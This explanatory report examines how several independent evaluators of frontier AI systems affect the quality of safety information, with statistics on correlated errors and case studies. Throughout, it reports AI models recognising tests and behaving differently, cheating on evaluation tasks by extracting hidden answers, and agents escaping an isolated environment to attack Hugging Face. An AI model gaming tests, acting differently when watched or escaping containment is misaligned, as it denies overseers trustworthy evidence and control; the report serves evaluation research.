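# Several Independent Evaluators of Frontier AI Systems: What Competition Among Them Does to the Quality of Safety Information

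## Who evaluates frontier AI systems and what they report

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the software around them. Developers, the companies that build these systems, test their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Outside evaluators, including non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes in several countries, now test them too, mostly by agreement with the developer. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law yet required developers to submit to outside evaluation or specified how thorough an evaluation should be.

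Companies keep much of the evidence about a model's safety private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Legislators and insurers then learn about the risk through the evaluators' judgement. It is hard to settle whether such judgements become more reliable when several organisations supply them, or whether one regulator would do better, partly because people mean different things by "several evaluators".

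### From a question to a decision

An evaluation begins with a question about a particular risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, began by asking whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to spread copies of itself across the internet. TIME described the work in 2024. The models of that year are long out of date, but the procedure is still a good example.

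METR needed a model to test, which requires the developer's cooperation. The version an evaluator needs depends on what it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, notes in its report on third-party assessments that a version with limited safety training may help an evaluator test underlying abilities, while testing safeguards requires a model that has them. Evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model in 2026. It narrowed its assessment and then got four days, NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

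Evaluators then test the model and try to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. METR's researchers looked for the prompts that produced the best performance, gave the model tools that would help it replicate, and trained it further on component tasks such as searching through a large number of files. The score can also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test, so two teams may test the same model on the same problems and get different results. Realistic tests can also be expensive: in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that to test responsibly for the exploitation of unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

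Evaluators then have to interpret the score. METR reasoned that if a model with all these advantages got nowhere near replicating itself, neither it nor a slightly more powerful model would manage to after release. This inference depends heavily on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, since a model may fail only because they tested it carelessly. Barnes expected METR to grow less sure of its assessments as models improved. NPR reports that evaluators now also worry that models recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to pass. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that results are very difficult to extend beyond the specific settings of a test. He still sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

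Evaluators report their findings to the developer and sometimes to the public. Some publish in full on their own websites, but often the public gets only a passage in the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a new model, with little detail about the methods. Government testing can produce even less public information. An American executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give federal testers voluntary access up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the testing framework was still confidential that September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part.

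The developer usually makes the final decision. In the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, company staff first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as substantially assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. In practice, they repeat this cycle of testing and fixing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the barrier that matters for harm. Some evaluators therefore want testing to happen during training. They can point to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

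### Abilities, safeguards, conduct and companies

METR's replication work was a capability test, which measures what a model can do. A safeguard test measures whether a determined user can get at a dangerous ability despite the developer's protections, perhaps by rephrasing a refused request or by persisting over a long conversation until the model complies. A conduct test measures whether the model lies, cheats on a task or works covertly against its developer's intentions when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

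*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit therefore covers the company as well as the model. The auditor judges whether a developer meets a stated standard, while another evaluator might only describe what it found.

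A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. A highly capable model may be well guarded, and a developer with reassuring test results may keep its model files where a thief could reach them. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error", and they point out that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. They also propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust, and the best current practice reaches the lowest level.

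### The organisations

METR is the best-known non-profit. It had 20 employees when TIME visited. CNBC (2026) reported in October 2026 that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that, according to Barnes, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, so money may no longer be its main constraint. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents and also examines developers' own tests.

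In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its legal form, so the lists that often include it among non-profits are out of date. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell products that monitor AI agents. Philanthropy continues to support its governance and part of its research.

Among the commercial firms, Vals AI builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, supplies Anthropic with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic pays for this work directly.

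Governments also run their own institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In half a year, donors committed about seven times CAISSI's annual funding to METR. They may spread that money over several years, but the comparison still shows how little public testing capacity the United States has for private evaluators to add to.

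### Repeating a test, changing the method, dividing the questions

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for which a developer might bring in an outsider.

- **Confirmation** means checking work that the developer has already done. The assessor may re-run an important test, review whether the test measures what it claims to measure, or trace the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
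- **Robustness** means examining the same safety claim by a different method, one that the assessor chooses.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the in-house team could not have designed.

Confirmation and robustness both require two parties to look at the same thing, but supplementation does not. The biosecurity specialist may be the only person who ever studies that risk in that model, in which case nobody else could notice her mistakes.

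The Forum's distinction concerns one outsider working beside a developer, but much the same distinction applies to "multiple evaluators". The phrase can mean that several organisations repeat one test. Repetition exposes faulty code, biased scoring and results that depend on the wording of a prompt, but it cannot reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, because every repetition has the same fault. Exact repetition is also difficult because models give varying answers to the same input and a developer may be unwilling to share confidential parts of the set-up.

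"Multiple evaluators" can also mean that several organisations use different methods to study the same question about the same model. The Forum holds that agreement between them strengthens confidence in the model's safety, which seems right if the methods do not share a hidden assumption. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the model may be dangerous under one method and harmless under another, or one team may have done poor work.

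The organisations may instead divide the risks among themselves, with one testing for biological risks and another for hacking. This covers more risks, but no organisation checks another's findings.

A recent arrangement shows how easily these meanings are confused. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can fairly be called four independent organisations examining OpenAI, but their assignments differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour. This is a form of confirmation, but it checks the tests and need not repeat them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, which is close to pure supplementation, since ITPro's *OpenAI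 pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Six people at Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. One of the four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which may overlap with METR's study of monitoring, but otherwise the four organisations mostly address different questions.

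The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations across a range of risk areas and to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. Conclusions can differ only where two evaluators have studied the same question, so a developer that gave each risk area to a single organisation would meet the first request but leave evaluators with no differing conclusions to share.

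### What makes safety information good

Information quality here means how much published findings improve a reader's estimate of risk. This excludes confidential work such as a private federal review, which may help a developer repair its model but gives outside readers almost no information. Information quality has four parts.

*Accuracy* is how close a finding comes to the truth about the system. It is reduced by weak elicitation or by a model that behaves differently when tested. *Coverage* is how many of the relevant risks, models and companies anyone has examined, including models that a developer uses only internally. *Comparability* is whether a reader can compare one result with another. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that comparability is currently poor, because assessors lack technical standards and so design and analyse their studies differently. *Timeliness* is whether a finding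 arrives before the decision it should inform and still holds afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it.

Improving one of these parts can worsen another. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which helped timeliness but reduced coverage and probably accuracy. A single compulsory test for all developers would make results easy to compare, but any flaw in the test would affect every result. Using several evaluators can involve similar trade-offs, so a claim that it produces "better information" is unclear unless it specifies which part improves.

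### Compared with which regulator?

The usual alternative to several evaluators is a single regulator, but that term covers very different bodies. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. CAISSI has no comparable authority, $10 million a year and no current publications, so almost any group of evaluators would compare well with it. A hypothetical agency with several hundred specialists, a legal right of access and a duty to publish would be much harder to improve on. It could apply the same test to every developer and would not have to negotiate over how much time its specialists get. A fourth kind of regulator would license private bodies to run tests instead of testing systems itself. This is the model behind the independent verification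 organisations in California's new legislation, and it would combine one regulator with several evaluators.

Anyone who claims that several evaluators give better safety information than one regulator needs to say which regulator they mean and whether they expect the gain in accuracy, coverage, comparability or timeliness.

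## How much a second or third evaluator adds

A reader who compares two evaluators' findings can catch some of the mistakes the evaluators don't share. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement is reassuring but adds no information. The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of errors go together. At r = 0, knowing one evaluator's error doesn't help predict the other's, and at r = 1 the two errors rise and fall together exactly. Given r, it is easy to calculate how much each extra evaluator adds.

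### Averaging several estimates

Suppose that n evaluators each estimate the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model can complete, and a reader averages their estimates. Each estimate has the same error variance, s², which is the average squared error when overestimates and underestimates balance out. Every pair of evaluators has the same correlation, r. The variance of the average is then:

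s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding evaluators shrinks the term (1 − r)/n but not the r in front of it. If one estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, averaging four independent estimates reduces the typical error to 5 points. At r = 0.5, averaging four estimates reduces it only to 7.9 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 7.1.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of evaluators, meaning the number of fully independent evaluators whose average would be equally accurate:

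n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four evaluators at r = 0.5 are therefore worth 1.6 independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of evaluators is worth more than two independent ones.

| Correlation r | Two evaluators | Three | Four | Ten | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 2 |
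| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The gains also diminish quickly. At r = 0.5, the second evaluator adds the equivalent of one-third of an independent evaluator, the third adds one-sixth, and the fourth adds one-tenth.

The formula overstates the benefit of adding evaluators when they share a constant bias. If weak elicitation leads all of them to underestimate a model by 15 points, their average is also 15 points too low. But r may still be small, because it measures only how errors vary together from case to case. The formula also assumes that every finding reaches the reader and that each evaluator works as hard as it would if it were the only one.

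### Missed dangers and false alarms

Evaluators often have to judge whether a danger exists, which leaves no numerical estimates to average. If three evaluators each miss 30% of real dangers, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of them (0.3³).

Now suppose that no evaluator can detect 20% of dangers, perhaps because the model never shows them during a test. Each evaluator still misses 30% of all dangers if it misses 12.5% of the rest. If those misses are independent, the share that all three miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%. The second evaluator cuts the misses from 30% to 21.3%, the third removes about one more point, and adding more evaluators could not bring them below 20%. Someone who saw only each evaluator's own record could not tell this case from one in which all misses are independent.

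More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each of three evaluators wrongly reports a danger in 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others, at least one will do so in 14.3% of them (1 − 0.95³). A decision-maker can avoid most of these false alarms by acting only when a majority, or all three, report a danger, but will then miss more real dangers.

| When to act | False alarms | Dangers missed, independent misses | Dangers missed, 20% invisible to all |
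|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's alarm (no others) | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Any alarm among three | 14.3% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 65.7% | 46.4% |

Requiring unanimous approval from the three evaluators before a model is released is the same as the any-alarm rule, because one objection stops the release.

Blind spots change which rule looks best. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. If evaluators' misses are independent, acting on any alarm instead of waiting for a majority catches about 19 more dangerous models and wrongly flags about 122 more harmless ones, or roughly six false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. With the blind spot, it catches only about three more, with about 37 false alarms for each. Acting on any alarm could still be worthwhile if a false alarm means a week of further testing and a missed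 danger means a catastrophe, but the trade-off is much worse than it would be with independent misses.

The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states that if voters are independent and each is right more often than chance, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. If independent evaluators each catch 70% of dangers, a majority vote among three catches 78.4%, and a majority vote among nine catches about 90%.

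The independence condition requires the voters' errors to be unrelated once the true answer is fixed, so it is not enough that they never discuss the case. The accuracy condition matters too, because an evaluator who notices a danger that most others miss will be outvoted. If each evaluator catches only 30% of some unusual kind of danger, a majority of three catches 21.6% and a majority of nine about 10%.

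### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People who work apart may still make related mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority of their outputs. Software engineers assumed that the teams' mistakes would be unrelated. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to hardware, where parts wear out independently, so spares can greatly improve reliability.

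Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, all working from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more random inputs and checked the outputs against a program that had already gone through several million tests.

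The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many. The z statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

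In the preliminary analysis, every fault found in more than one program appeared at both universities, so using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

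Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that experiments at UCLA with a stricter method had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics should not have counted identical faults, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested for it on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

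Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. Their critics may also have been right that stricter methods reduce shared failures, but nobody had run the controlled experiment that would settle it. Redundancy still helped. In the figures Knight and Leveson give in their reply, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 0.004%. That failure rate is roughly 17 times lower, but the improvement is far smaller than independent failures would have given.

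The worst dangers from AI are rare, so evaluators who look for catastrophic behaviour have few confirmed cases on which to compare their misses. Butler and Finelli describe a similar problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent where failures must be extremely rare.

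### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The best measurements of r in AI evaluation are for language models that grade other models' answers. Evaluators rely on these "judges" because people cannot read every transcript, and a panel of judges from several companies looks much like a panel of independent experts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

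Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judging the logical relation between pairs of sentences, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same abilities, facing the same mix of easy and hard items, would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

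Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and found an even higher correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the correlation was 0.60. The models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

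Voting can also discard a correct answer that a member of the group found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Sometimes no member finds the correct answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counts 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Those models are old now, but the pattern is a small-scale version of the blind spot in the missed-danger example.

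These values of r come from models answering set questions, and organisations that employ people may judge more independently. Kohli estimates that human panels on the same items were about twice as independent as the models, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Measuring r for METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes would require many cases in which several of them had judged the same risk and the correct answer later became known.

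### Why AI evaluators err together

Evaluators often have the same limited view of a model. Brundage and colleagues note that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion and often allows only "black-box" use, in which the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. No evaluator with only this access can detect a danger that is visible only inside the model. Short deadlines also make evaluators' methods more alike. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, and can work quickly only by relying on existing tools such as public benchmarks and shared prompting resources. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice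 before a release.

AI judges are another source of error that evaluators can share. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. Two evaluators who use the same judge will both have this bias, and the correlations above suggest that choosing judges from different companies would remove only part of it.

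Evaluators that appear to contribute separately may still share tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines joint tests by national AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but a lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues cannot show that the division of work caused these failures, but they note that the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the scoring.

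The evidence on staff backgrounds is thinner. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and NPR notes that evaluators can have personal connections to the companies they assess. Such people may understand the models unusually well, but they may also agree about which risks deserve attention. Adan and colleagues raise a related concern that organisations which already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of standards such as AEF-1, and that their assumptions may not hold elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this raises r. Knight and Leveson's students had varied educations and still made the same errors, so hiring from different places may help less than hoped.

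The hardest cause of shared errors to remove is test recognition, because it comes from the model. If a model behaves differently whenever a task looks artificial, evaluators with separate staff, tools and funders can all record the same misleading behaviour.

Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the British AI Security Institute, whose researchers asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But when nobody asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who looked only for such remarks would have concluded that models were recognizing tests less often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning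 to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models also went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

Models can behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's older o3 model. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment on Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor.

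Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, a model may misbehave because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no consequences, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring test recognition. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

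This study used only six models and approximate matching, so it supports only tentative conclusions. It still gives a reason to use several evaluators, because tests that appear to the model to have different purposes may err in different directions. If all the tests still look like tests, agreement among evaluators supports only a claim about how the model behaves when tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that would limit safety claims in this way.

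### Which differences help most

Superficial variety among judges does little to reduce the correlation between them. Rewording the prompt left the correlation in Kohli's panel almost unchanged. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three judges from Google. The correlation between frontier judges and much weaker open-weight models (models anyone can download) was only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

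However, a more independent panel can be less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Some loss of individual accuracy can still be worthwhile if the reader weights the findings sensibly. Suppose a second evaluator has twice the error variance of the first but makes unrelated errors. If the reader gives the first evaluator twice the weight, the pair is worth 1.5 evaluators. Two evaluators who are both as accurate as the first, but whose errors are correlated at r = 0.5, are worth only 1.33.

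Differences between organisations are probably most valuable when they change what an evaluator can observe. One might study the model's internal activity while another reads its outputs, or examine records of real use while another runs tests. In the example with the 20% blind spot, adding an ordinary third evaluator cuts the joint misses from 21.3% to 20.2%. If deeper access made half of the invisible dangers visible to that evaluator, and it missed 12.5% of them, the same rate as for other dangers, the joint misses would fall to 11.4%.

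Some evidence suggests that deeper access reveals such things. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model, it found that the model recognized a test without saying so 6.5% of the time, whereas its written reasoning mentioned this only 0.8% of the time. Having human experts check a sample of the AI graders' decisions should also help, because Kohli's human panels were much more independent.

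Developers and governments can test which combinations of evaluators work. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. Researchers could look for shared mistakes among organisations by training models to have known hidden behaviours, giving them to several evaluators without telling them what to look for, and counting how often all the evaluators miss a behaviour.

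## What happened when several organisations tested the same AI system

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that more than one organisation examined. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its half the same day. A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

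ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, also scored Sol. OpenAI repeated the test with its own software and reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for Sol's successor. The last case is the attack on Hugging Face, on which OpenAI wrote a technical report. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

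| System | Examined by | Access and time | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Anthropic (Bowman and colleagues) | Public models with some filters relaxed; June and early July 2025 | Do they act harmfully in simulated settings? | None egregiously misaligned; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with misuse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Could it automate AI research? | No, but no robust measurement of its abilities |
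| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, repeating ARC Prize's test | Its own model and harness | How well does it learn unfamiliar games? | About three times the earlier score |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | Two harnesses | The same | 62.7% with one, 99.9% with the other |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own systems, alerts and training runs | What happened, and why did safeguards fail? | Agents cheated on impossible tasks and sought solutions online |
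| The same agents | Wijk and colleagues | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | What did the agents do, and why? | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |

In these cases, outside organisations sometimes asked the same question as the developer, but no two of them independently asked the same question about the same model. METR studied whether Sol could automate AI research, ARC Prize studied how it learned games, and SecureBio spent its four days with Astra on biology. The cases therefore show more about what an outsider adds to a developer's own work than about what a second outsider adds to the first. They are also too few and too different to show how often evaluators agree.

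### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR could score these attempts in different ways, and it published the result for each.

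| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, behind Claude Mythos |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Almost two working weeks, with enormous uncertainty |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts | Nearly seven working weeks, a huge leap |

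Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Because the time horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, the same ten runs can put the model below, above or exactly at the threshold.

With Sol, the problem was worst on the long tasks, which are the most informative about a highly capable model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of these tasks, which explains the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, while for Sol it is almost 900 times. The estimate of more than 270 hours for Sol is an extrapolation,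 because the longest tasks take a person about a day.

None of the three rules is obviously right. Scoring an attempt as a failure because the model cheated ignores the possibility that it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for skill at the task when it used a leaked answer, although finding the leak also takes some skill. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

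METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The inference seems reasonable, but the conclusion is less independent than the phrase "external evaluation" suggests, since some of the decisive evidence came from OpenAI itself.

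A second evaluator with the same tasks and harness would have had to choose among the same three rules, but one with different tasks might have helped more. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another team might have seen less cheating and obtained a usable estimate. It might instead have missed cheating that METR caught, and reported a high score with a narrow interval.

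### Two harnesses on the same day

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. If Astra leaves a rule of the game out of its notes, it has to discover that rule again. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

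Other results fit this explanation. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before acting), the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times faster. Reasoning effort also mattered much less once Astra could keep its reasoning. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the effort settings with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still wide at maximum effort, where Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

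Readers who saw only the lower figure would have believed that more than a third of the benchmark was still beyond Astra, while those who saw only the higher one would have believed the benchmark was solved. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

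Many readers saw a comparison that mixed results from the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The outlet had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which still indicates a large improvement over Sol, but part of the apparent jump came from the software around the model.

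OpenAI, as a second tester, had already exposed the effect. Its model Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so the low score puzzled OpenAI. It repeated the test in July with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, and the score roughly tripled. OpenAI reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each. This is probably the clearest benefit of repeated testing in the record, because the developer knew something about its model that the outside tester's standard procedure did not use.

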